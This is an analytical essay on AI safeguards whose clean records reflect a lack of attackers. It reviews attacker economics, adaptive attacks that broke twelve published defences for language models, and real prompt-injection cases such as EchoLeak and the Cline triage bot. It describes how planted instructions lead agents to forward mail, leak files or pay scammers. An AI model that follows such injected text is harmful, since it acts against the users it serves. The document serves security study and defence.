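# AI Safeguards That Hold Only Because No One Has Attacked Them

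## What it means for a safeguard to hold for lack of attackers

An AI safeguard is a measure meant to stop people from misusing an AI system or misrepresenting its output. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents is a safeguard, and so is a clause in a company's terms of service that forbids asking them. A safeguard may have a clean record because skilled people attacked it and failed, or because nobody with the skill has had a reason to try. The two cases can look alike from the outside until someone skilled has a reason to attack. Computer-security researchers faced the same puzzle well before chatbots, when they asked why most people who neglect basic precautions online come to no harm. Their answer is mostly economic and applies fairly well to AI.

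Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has tested how well a prototype filter withstands attack. According to its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to break the filter, with a reward of up to $15,000 on offer. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to answer a whole range of forbidden requests, in this case all ten questions on a list. Nobody found one. Now suppose that a furniture chain has bought a filter for the assistant that takes its online orders, and that no outsider has ever tried to get past it. That filter also has no universal jailbreaks on record, but nobody has looked for one.

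Only Anthropic's prototype had the clean result, and it refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run. Anthropic opened an updated version to the public for a week in February 2025, and someone broke it with a universal jailbreak before the week ended.

The furniture chain is invented, but filters in the same position as its own are probably common. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with limited human involvement. They found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the agents. The developers of 25 disclosed no internal safety results, and 9 agents had no documented guardrails. Missing information does not prove that an agent was never tested. An outside firm ran penetration tests on HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, but HubSpot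 did not describe the method or the results. When they asked the developers for corrections, only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

### Untested, tested and weak

Four kinds of safeguard are common in AI. A filter is usually a classifier, a program that sorts inputs or outputs into allowed and forbidden. A monitor tracks what an account does over time, so that the operator can investigate or ban its owner. A watermark is a signal placed in generated content so that software can later identify its source. Written rules include usage policies and the robots.txt file, in which a website's owner asks automated crawlers to stay away from some or all of its pages. These rules bind only people who choose to follow them or fear the consequences of breaking them.

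Coverage is uneven for all four. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 12 offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a rate limit. Three supported watermarks in generated media, and the developers of six stated that their crawlers respect robots.txt. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists this training among the most common safeguards, and everything below about filters also applies to it.

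A safeguard is untested if no capable and motivated attacker is known to have seriously tried to defeat it. It is tested if such attackers have tried, and their effort and its result are on record. It is weak if modest effort would defeat it, whether or not anyone has made that effort. "Untested" describes a safeguard's history rather than its strength, but people often treat "untested" and "weak" as implying each other. An untested safeguard may be excellent, and a safeguard still counts as tested if it failed quickly.

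The UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose staff try to break companies' safeguards as an attacker would, compared two leading systems released six months apart. It looked in both for a universal jailbreak that would draw out answers about biological misuse. Finding one took an expert 10 minutes on the first system, using a weakness that was already public, and more than seven hours on the second, where it required a new technique. The institute discovered this roughly forty-fold difference in expert effort by attacking the systems. It eventually broke both, as it has every system it has tested.

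The first of those systems was weak by any standard. Whether seven hours of a specialist's time counts as modest effort seems to depend on the attacker, since an intelligence service could easily spare that much of a specialist's time, while a bored teenager has no access to one. So a judgement that a safeguard is weak always depends on an assumption about the attacker.

The strength of a safeguard is hard to infer from something easier to measure, such as how capable the underlying model is. Using data from a public attack competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). Resistance seemed to depend instead on how much effort the company had put into building and testing its defences.

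### Why most insecure users escape harm

Most assets survive "not because they are impregnable, but because they are not targeted", Cormac Herley writes in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*. The traditional model of computer security assumes an attacker who tries every attack he has until one works, so the defender must block them all. Herley points out that this model cannot describe the internet, which he says has about two billion users. Even if there were two million attackers, which he thinks generous, users would outnumber them a thousand to one, so most people never meet an attacker that persistent. The model also cannot explain how most people can ignore most security advice without coming to regular harm.

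His explanation starts from a condition that any attacker who wants money has to meet:

E{G} − C > 0

Here E{G} is the expected gain, averaged over every attack including the failures, and C is the cost. Herley counts as cost not only breaking in but also finding victims worth attacking and turning access into money, both of which are harder than they sound. For instance, banks reverse fraudulent transfers once they discover them, so a thief with a stolen bank password needs a "money mule", a person who accepts the reversible transfer and sends on an irreversible one. Each mule is good for one or two uses before the transactions start to bounce. The supply of mules therefore limits password thieves, and stolen passwords sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar.

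Finding victims has some mathematics behind it. Suppose that a small fraction d of a population would be profitable to attack, and that the attacker can observe something about each person, such as a postcode or an occupation. Bayes' theorem then gives, approximately,

P(profitable | observed) ≈ d × P(observed | profitable) / P(observed | unprofitable)

If a fraction d of targets are profitable and the attacker needs a fraction T of attacks to succeed in order to break even, the trait must be at least T/d times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. In Herley's example, one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20, so the trait must be 500 times as common among profitable targets. For comparison, he cites mammography, where decades of work have produced a test that is positive about 14.5 times as often in women with cancer as in women without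 it. As d falls, there are fewer profitable targets and attackers can pick out a smaller share of them, so attacks that work technically become impossible to run at a profit.

An attacker can avoid having to choose victims by attacking everybody, but only if the attack scales. Herley calls an attack scalable when its cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked, so that C(2N) is far less than 2 · C(N), where C(N) is the cost of attacking N people. Phishing is the standard example, since sending a second million emails costs almost nothing after the first million. The cost of a non-scalable attack is proportional to the number of targets, because each one takes some work. Florêncio and Herley, in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), give the example of a password based on the name of the owner's dog. Learning one dog's name may occasionally open a bank account, but learning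 a million dogs' names costs far more than the accounts are worth, so using such a password is fairly safe across a population even though it looks reckless in any single case.

Attacking people one at a time is profitable when the targets are rich enough and visibly so. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* notes that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. An attacker who works target by target needs above-average victims, and so has reason to ignore nearly everyone. Some attacks on AI systems are scalable, such as a jailbreak that anyone can copy and paste, while others are not, such as a trap built around the habits of one company's assistant. Herley observes that scalable attacks are also conspicuous, and they alert both defenders and rival attackers. If a safeguard faces only non-scalable attacks, people may learn little about it for a long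 time.

There is decent evidence that attackers behave this way. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, cite earlier findings that attacks on the web concentrate on about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases. Their model explains this by the large upfront cost of building an exploit (a working attack on a particular flaw). The number of machines still open to a given exploit decays as N·θ·e^(−λt), where N is the number of target machines, θ the share with the flaw, and λ the rate at which owners patch it. The attacker keeps using the old exploit until its revenue no longer covers the cost of running it, and only then pays to build another. The model predicts that mass attackers will prefer easy flaws, take up new ones slowly and tend to use one per software version. Data on two million attack signatures recorded by the security firm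 Symantec supported these predictions.

A flaw can go unexploited for years simply because attackers have an easier one to use. Once defenders fix the easier flaw, attackers have more reason to try the other.

The argument so far depends on cost being more than negligible. If C were zero, or the prize infinitely valuable, the inequality would not rule out any attack. Herley accepts that the traditional model, in which Alice has to block every attack, would then apply again. He argues that cost is never exactly zero, because if it were, attackers would hit all targets all the time, and we would have to explain why there is so little spam. He calls attacker cost "the principal brake on attacker effort". A safeguard that holds for lack of attackers therefore depends on a cost that its owner does not set, and AI is already lowering that cost for some kinds of attack.

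### A break-even calculation

An invented example shows how sensitive the result is. Suppose that an image generator puts an invisible watermark in every picture, and that a competent engineer would need $2,000 worth of time and computing to work out how to remove it. Suppose also that buyers will pay an extra $0.05 for a picture without the mark. Ignoring all other costs, the number of pictures the attacker must sell to break even is the fixed cost divided by the value of each:

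$2,000 ÷ $0.05 = 40,000 pictures

An engineer with no customers waiting probably wouldn't bother to remove the watermark, so it would stay intact. If the value of a clean picture rises to $1, perhaps because large websites have started to reject marked ones, the engineer needs 2,000 sales. If the value stays at $0.05 but the cost falls to $50, perhaps because somebody has published most of the method, 1,000 sales are enough. The watermark itself is the same in both cases. It was weak from the start, if $2,000 counts as modest effort, and it remains untested until somebody tries to remove it.

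This calculation leaves out running costs, which determine whether the attack scales. If cleaning each picture uses one cent of computing, the margin drops to four cents and the break-even point rises to 50,000 pictures. If a person has to retouch each picture by hand at a cost of more than five cents, no volume of sales will cover the $2,000. An attack that succeeds half the time needs twice as many attempts, so Herley's inequality uses the average gain over all attempts, including failed ones.

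Attackers tend to have more to gain from getting past an AI model's safeguards as the model improves. Anthropic made this point about its Fable 5 model, saying it expected people who could profit from cyberattacks to be motivated to get around its safeguards, SecurityWeek reported in June 2026. By then, a bug bounty, which offers money for reported breaks, had run for over 1,000 hours without turning up a universal jailbreak. Someone nevertheless found a bypass serious enough to prompt US export controls. Anthropic responded with a new classifier, which blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

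### Other reasons for a quiet record

Lack of attackers is different from deterrence, though the two are easy to confuse. A deterred attacker exists, wants what the safeguard protects and might well get it, but holds back because they expect to be punished for trying. Anthropic notes that in ordinary use it could watch for accounts that repeatedly trigger its classifiers and investigate them. In the inequality, the expected penalty is part of C. Unlike the other items in C, it is partly under the defender's control, but it does little to deter someone who can open a new account under another name.

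A safeguard can also hold because it is secret. Anthropic planned one such safeguard when it released Fable 5, according to the blogger thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. For a narrow set of requests about developing frontier AI models, the system would alter the query or steer the model to be less helpful, without telling the user. After a strong public reaction, the company reversed the decision within 48 hours. While such a safeguard stays hidden, users can't adapt an attack to it and may not even realise there is anything to attack. Once it becomes public, it loses whatever protection the secrecy gave it.

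Some safeguards protect very little. If a customer talks the furniture chain's assistant into writing a poem, the chain loses a fraction of a cent. Herley quotes a textbook principle that computer assets "must be protected to a degree consistent with their value", and by that standard a weak filter is good enough here. But a safeguard can attract no attackers and still protect something whose loss would be a disaster. The inequality includes the attacker's gain but not the victim's loss, and breaking such a safeguard may offer nothing to someone who wants to make money.

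### Attackers who do not need a profit

Herley's argument covers only attackers who are after money. Others can skip the hardest step, turning access into money, because getting in is their whole aim. The journal version of the article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, discusses Mat Honan, a *Wired* journalist whose attackers worked for several hours, got into a Twitter account and an iTunes account, and wiped several devices, erasing his digital life. Honan lost no money and felt lucky that they had not gone on to his bank accounts. Herley thinks he was almost certainly wrong about that, since anyone who tried to make money from that access would probably have been disappointed. A defender who assumed that attackers only act for profit would have judged this attack unlikely.

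One could extend the model by letting G stand for anything an attacker values. Allodi and colleagues allow for this when they say that revenue may take the form of kudos on hacker forums. But nobody can quantify kudos, so the inequality, though still true, is no longer useful for prediction.

Many of the people who attack AI safeguards are hobbyists and researchers. When a researcher announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 in 2026, Anthropic disputed it. The journalist Kovacs reported that the company had found that some of the outputs did not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. Whoever was right, a person who announces a jailbreak gives up the chance to sell it quietly. Profit does not fully explain the behavior of even the paid attackers. If one of the 183 people who attacked Anthropic's prototype had won the full $15,000, the group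 would have averaged about $5 an hour. Some of them presumably overrated their chances, but it is hard to believe that most took part for the money.

States are different because they have budgets as well as motives. Allodi and colleagues exclude the highly specialised groups that pick a few valuable targets, study them closely and build an attack to fit. These groups account for a small fraction of all attacks, and the evidence that attackers avoid work does not cover them. Ideologues may have less skill and money, but they don't need to break even either. A political group that wanted one fabricated photograph to pass as real might well pay the whole $2,000 to clean it.

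## Published defences for language models that failed against adaptive attackers

Academic researchers can publish a successful attack even if it makes no money, so they have a reason to attack safeguards that criminals would ignore. In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, reported attacks on twelve recent defences for language models. They broke all twelve, most with an attack success rate above 90%, although the designers of most had reported rates close to zero. The paper later appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a leading computer-security conference.

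Two of the twelve defences were tested against jailbreaks, in which the attacker is the user. The other ten were tested against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, and the model follows them against the user's wishes.

### The twelve defences

Three of the defences add text to the prompt. Spotlighting marks untrusted material so the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a string optimised to make the model refuse harmful requests. Three others change the model through training. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train it to ignore instructions that appear in data, and Circuit Breakers trains it to stop when it starts to produce harmful output.

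Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters. The last two defences, Data Sentinel and MELON, depend on a secret. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure as a sign that the model followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a dummy task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action was probably prompted by the text it read rather than by the user's request.

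Nasr and colleagues left out systems that fix an agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted. They explain that their attacks would be guaranteed to fail against such systems in most of their scenarios, though these systems also handle fewer tasks. So the twelve failures are evidence about defences that need a model to recognise or resist an attack, but provide rather little evidence about defences that limit what the agent can do.

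### Static and adaptive results

A static test runs a fixed list of old attacks against a defence, while an adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to beat the particular defence being tested. Nasr and colleagues produced adaptive attacks in four ways: with gradient descent, with reinforcement learning, with a search in which a language model keeps revising earlier attempts, and with human attackers.

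They ran eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office work and books travel while an attacker plants instructions in what it reads. The table compares the benchmark's built-in attack with the search attack, which could query the target up to 800 times per task. All the defences ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro except MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | Family | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median queries to first success |
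|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | Secret check | 0% | 89% | 20 |

The static figures come from the attackers' own run and can differ from the designers' published results. MetaSecAlign's designers, for example, reported 2% on this benchmark. Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor did little to stop even the stock attack on Gemini.

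The adaptive attack succeeded on every task when there was no defence, so PIGuard's 71% is an improvement. But PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

The results for another model, GPT-5 Mini, are more worrying for anyone who relies on static tests. The stock attack never succeeded against it, with or without a defence, so a static test would have given a perfect score to all seven add-on defences and to the undefended model. The search attack succeeded on 75% of tasks with no defence and on 47% to 81% with one of the defences.

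The other four defences, Circuit Breakers, StruQ, RPO and Data Sentinel, failed in separate tests. Attackers using reinforcement learning got past Circuit Breakers on 100% of a standard set of harmful requests, and past StruQ in every case tried. Attackers could still make a model protected by Data Sentinel perform a task of their choosing, which it did with over 80% accuracy, about as well as a model with no defence.

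Data Sentinel failed even though its designers had already tested it against their own adaptive attacks and reported almost no misses. How hard the attacker tried seems to matter more than whether a test counts as adaptive.

MELON was harder to attack when its design was secret. On the Llama 3.3 70B model, attackers who knew nothing about the design succeeded 76% of the time, and attackers who knew it fully succeeded 95% of the time.

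### Human and automated attackers

For the human attacks, Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Competitors typed in an attack, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again. They beat every challenge, although nobody told them whether a defence was in place.

People and the search attack both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded on each of these, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because many people worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. Three individuals attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

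The competition also shows how much depends on what one counts. When Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with extended reasoning and no defence, 11.1% of submissions to one challenge succeeded. With MELON in place, 0.4% did. That looks like excellent protection, but if attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 500 would be

1 − (1 − 0.004)^500 ≈ 0.87

The same defence can look strong when attack success is measured per attempt and weak when it is measured per task. The 90% figures above are rates per task. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports rates per attempt from a larger competition, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. The rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model.

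Automated attackers have since improved a great deal. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a model that OpenAI trained specifically to attack other models. The training used about as much computing as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. On scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, GPT-Red found more working attacks than the human red-teamers (people who attack a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses). The finding that human attackers outperform automated ones may therefore already be out of date.

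### Why the original tests misled

Many designers had tested their defences only against a fixed list of attacks, which shows only that a defence stops those attacks. Some of them had also trained their defences on known attacks, and Nasr and colleagues argue that such defences overfit to those examples. Other designers had used automated optimisers, but these were weak and not designed for the defence being tested.

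Designers faced little outside pressure to do better. A defence that exists mainly as a paper and some code protects nothing a thief could sell, so the attacker's expected gain in Herley's inequality is close to zero. Often the only person with a reason to attack it is its designer, who presumably wants the attacks to fail. This explanation fits Model Armor less well, since Google sells it as a product. Nasr and colleagues think designers are often in the best position to find the weaknesses, and ask them to spend some time trying to break their own defences by hand.

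A smaller experiment earlier in 2025 had produced a similar result. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on 100 cases. In half of the cases, the hidden instruction told the agent to do direct harm, such as making a payment, and in the other half to steal data. The agents ran on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, but only six of the defences could be applied to Llama3-8B.

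Zhan and colleagues tested defences against prompt injection on two agents, one using Vicuna and the other Llama. Without a defence, plain injections succeeded in 56% of cases against the Vicuna agent and 9% against the Llama agent. Most of the defences lowered these rates, in one case from 56% to 12%. The team then optimised an attack against each defence, and every one of these attacks succeeded more than half the time. A detector that had caught 61% of the plain injections caught 1% of the optimised ones aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at the Llama agent.

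One comparison, using a filter that blocks garbled text, separates the effect of adapting to a defence from the effect of using a stronger attack. Against the Vicuna agent, attack strings optimised without regard to the filter succeeded in 24% of cases, while strings optimised with the filter in mind succeeded in 76%. The experiment favoured the attacker, who had full access to the model, the defence and the prompts. It also tested each defence alone, and a combination might have done better.

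Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured what an attacker gains from having several turns. Their benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, has 21 scenarios, such as protecting a password or judging a paper submitted to a conference. In each scenario, one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker sees the defender's earlier answers, but the defender has no memory of earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in a total of 945 battles.

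The attacker's success rate on the first turn was 0% against Claude and GPT-5.4, and 1% against Gemini. After 15 rounds, it was 7.9% against Claude, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and the rates were still rising when the battles stopped. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%.

More attempts would raise the success rate even if the attacker learned nothing, so Jain and colleagues ran a control on three scenarios. Attackers given 15 attempts won 13 of 36 battles when they could see their earlier attempts, and none when they couldn't. In another set of battles, the attackers' success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defender was allowed to remember.

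Jain and colleagues recorded the inputs from 62 successful battles and replayed them. The inputs worked again in 67% of trials on the same model, but in only 12% on a different model. This helps explain why lists of old attacks become less useful over time. If a tester runs attacks that broke one model against another, most will fail, and the second model will look safer than it is. The experiments were small, with five battles for most combinations, and the attacking models sometimes refused to attack, which probably lowered the rates.

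The gap between static and adaptive results isn't always as wide as Nasr and colleagues found. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) re-tests published defences on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The success rate of the most effective attack on each defence, averaged across defences, was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On another small model the gap was 11.5 percentage points. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign again did well against static attacks and much worse against adaptive ones, which succeeded up to 50% of the time.

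Defences for image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after tiny changes to its pixels, had already failed in the same way. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting such altered pictures. The following year they and Anish Athalye showed that a common kind of defence gave "a false sense of security", because it obstructed the usual attack without removing the weakness. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and others applied adaptive attacks to a later set of defences. Carlini and Tramèr also co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*, which suggests that few people do this work well. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models are harder to test than image classifiers were. With images, researchers could limit the attacker to small pixel changes and use an optimiser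 to find the worst case, yet even that problem remains largely unsolved. With text, there is no agreed limit on what the attacker may write, automated search is less reliable, and people disagree about which outputs count as harmful.

### Defences that held in 2026

Some defences have since survived adaptive attacks, and the better results mostly come from ordinary software outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups for protecting secrets against an AI attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks in total. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The one that held was a filter in the application's code, which checked each reply before the user saw it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Looking for a known secret is much easier than deciding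 whether an answer is dangerous, so I don't expect the result to carry over to filters on dangerous questions.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, a 2025 system that checks each action an agent wants to take against a set of permissions. A standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack written to fool Progent's only model-based part, which updates the permissions, succeeded 2.6% of the time. The researchers, who work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle, used one small model and one hand-written attack. They say the low success rate of that attack may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Progent also cut the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

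Other designers have begun to attack their own defences before publishing them. The defence in *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) stopped 94% of static injections and 87% of adaptive ones, and all 12 adaptive attempts to get an unauthorised action approved failed. *MINE* (2026) describes a filter that stayed usable against an attack built with full knowledge of its algorithm, while rival defences either let the attack through or removed text the model needed. The designers chose the attacker in both tests, as Data Sentinel's designers had.

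*RAISED* (2026) is more cautious and claims only that its defence resists static attacks. It also reports an automated adaptive attack, but against most configurations the attack never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper states that a failed optimisation run is not evidence of robustness.

Models themselves have also become harder to attack. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, and Wallace and colleagues call it the company's most robust model to date, but add that robustness "remains far from solved". The most detailed recent figures come from Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), which used 16 cooperating AI agents to attack a range of models in 100 invented scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon resisted at least 99% of the time within 150 queries when the attackers were weaker Gemini models. When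 the attackers were copies of Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted 87% of the time within 150 queries and 66% within the full budget of 320. Three leading open-weight models resisted only 1% of the time at the full budget.

Tests with only the weaker attackers would have made Gemini 4 Argon look practically immune. The figures do not translate directly into real harm, because the hidden instructions asked for harmless actions and the researchers had switched off Google's protections outside the model. The attacker's resources also matter for defences meant to stop people from retraining a model for harmful purposes. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines six of these defences. Continuing the same attack for longer raised harmfulness in all 72 defended runs, and in most cases the defences had only delayed the increase.

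### Whether real attackers have this many attempts

These attackers may be unrealistic. Researchers can query a target hundreds of times, and in the tests on filters, the search attack also received the detector's confidence score. Someone who hides instructions on a web page may get only one attempt and never learn how the agent responded.

Attackers do worse when they can't learn from their own attempts on the target. Those without a record of their earlier attempts had no success in Jain and colleagues' control condition. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that attacks optimised on small open models failed to transfer to GPT-5, and concluded that the need for access to the target is a real barrier. Even with that access, their best method succeeded against GPT-5 only about 5% of the time.

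The median successful search against a defended Gemini 2.5 Pro took between 14 and 46 queries, so the attackers did not need unlimited attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Limiting attempts therefore helps, but an attacker allowed only ten still succeeds about a third of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time, so the attack apparently fails on some tasks however often it is tried.

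An attacker can also practise in private when the target runs on a model that anyone can pay to use. Hofer and colleagues found that attacks optimised over a set of tasks worked on tasks the attacker had never seen, provided the model stayed the same. The attacker can therefore pay once to find an attack, as with the $2,000 for the watermark in the earlier example, and use it against many victims.

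Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. A company whose attackers only copy old prompts may for years see attacks succeed at close to the rate measured in static tests. Adapting an attack to a defence used to take a patient expert, which kept most attackers from trying, but the 16 agents in Kurakin and colleagues' experiment did it without one.

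## AI agents that read untrusted text

Anyone who can email a person can try to give instructions to the AI agent that reads that person's mail. The agent's language model receives the user's request and the emails as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from text it should only read. An agent that can only read is a small risk, but one that can also send mail, spend money or run code can carry out an attacker's instructions. Researchers demonstrated this weakness, called prompt injection, long before criminals showed much interest in it. Most published defences fail against attackers who adapt to them.

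Sander Schulhoff's *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* gives the example of an assistant for Gmail. The user asks it to read the day's emails and forward the operational ones to a chief of staff. One email, sent by an attacker, contains an instruction to forward mail to the attacker's address. The assistant follows that instruction and may also finish the user's task, so nothing looks wrong.

Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, an early public competition in prompt injection, and co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*. In his studies, agents were much easier to attack than chatbots that refuse to discuss weapons. He thinks this is probably because a developer can tell a model never to talk about bombs, but a mail assistant has to send some emails and not others.

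### Why Schulhoff saw no serious damage

Around the start of 2026, Schulhoff wrote that there had not yet been "any really damaging instances" of prompt injection or jailbreaking. He thought this was because few organisations had deployed agents widely and the agents were not yet very good. He expected people to lose money and data, or get hurt, once capable agents were in wide use.

Researchers reported a prompt injection flaw in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. The company said it had patched the flaw, the researchers found that it still worked, and the cycle repeated. Schulhoff believed that nobody could patch such flaws without removing much of what the browser does, but that nobody had yet exploited them in a real attack. On his account, users were safe mainly because criminals weren't trying.

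### Demonstrations and real attempts

The most alarming cases of 2025 were researchers' demonstrations. In April, Invariant Labs showed that a rogue add-on could make an assistant send a user's entire WhatsApp history to a stranger, as SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts. The user did not have to approve the add-on, because it changed how the assistant used the WhatsApp tool that the user had already approved. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, followed in June. Hive Security describes how a single email could make Copilot send company files to an attacker, even if the recipient never opened it. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) counts four research teams that broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, each in a different way.

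Criminals started with more modest attacks on AI systems that screen emails and ads. An email of 6 September 2025 posed as an invoice from Booking.com and carried hidden instructions for any AI scanner to classify it as harmless, according to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, from March 2026, describes a scam website, first reported in December 2025, that sold "military glasses" at a fake discount. The site contained 24 injection attempts aimed at AI systems that review ads. Unit 42, a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this a bypass of ad review, but it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad checker.

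The most common prompt injections in email seem to be attempts to get an AI security tool to classify a message as harmless. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, report that these attempts account for almost all the prompt injection they have been seeing in the wild. This fits Herley's point about the cost of turning access into money. A phisher already has a way to profit from a person's mistake and only needs the injection to get the message past a filter, while a thief who takes over an agent still has to find a way to make money from it.

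Injection attempts on the open web were mostly crude. Google searched several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, an archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages a month, for known injection phrases. Its Gemini model sorted the hits by intent, and people checked the results. Many were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or requests that AI agents stay away. A small number tried to steal data and others tried to delete files, but Google found no significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. Detections of malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and the search will miss injections that don't use the known phrases.

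By July 2026 some attackers were trying to get agents to pay them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, describes a website posing as documentation for a software library. In hidden text, the attackers told visiting agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, with no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox on 26 different models. The agent paid when it ran on four of them: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

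Zscaler calls this "measurable real-world impact", which is an overstatement because the test used no real money. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than $3 and may have come from earlier scams. Even a $3 payment would not have proved that an agent paid, because the site also showed its payment options to human visitors. A second site, which impersonated the cryptocurrency service DeBank, fooled two of the 26 models, each under different conditions. It fooled none of them when Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison.

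In October 2026, Sublime Security, an email-security company, reported an invoice fraud campaign with hidden instructions for email agents. The invoices were for about $88,000 and usually went to financial controllers, according to *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026). To a human reader, the messages looked like ordinary invoice fraud, with a fabricated email thread and a discount about to expire. The fraudsters could therefore still profit by deceiving the recipients, even if every agent ignored the hidden instructions.

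At least one large company has used prompt injection for a purpose other than theft. In early December 2026, a developer found that Alibaba Cloud was answering some of his agent's routine queries with a request for information about his computer. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) lists the requested details, including the machine's login name, its public IP address and the agent's own operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud said it was trying to counter suspected automated abuse and would stop sending such prompts. The developer supplied nothing, and there is no evidence that any agent did.

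### The attack on Cline

The clearest attack with victims involved Cline, a company whose coding agent programmers install on their own machines. It took place on 17 February 2026, within weeks of Schulhoff's essay. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the company had set up a separate AI bot in December 2025 to sort bug reports on GitHub, where it keeps its code. The bot ran on Anthropic's Claude and could execute commands. Any GitHub user could file a report and so try to give the bot instructions.

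The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until Khan published it on 9 February, and then removed the bot within 30 minutes. It also began replacing the credentials that an attacker could have reached through the bot, but deleted the wrong one and left an exposed publishing credential active. Eight days later someone used that credential to release an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which remained available for about eight hours.

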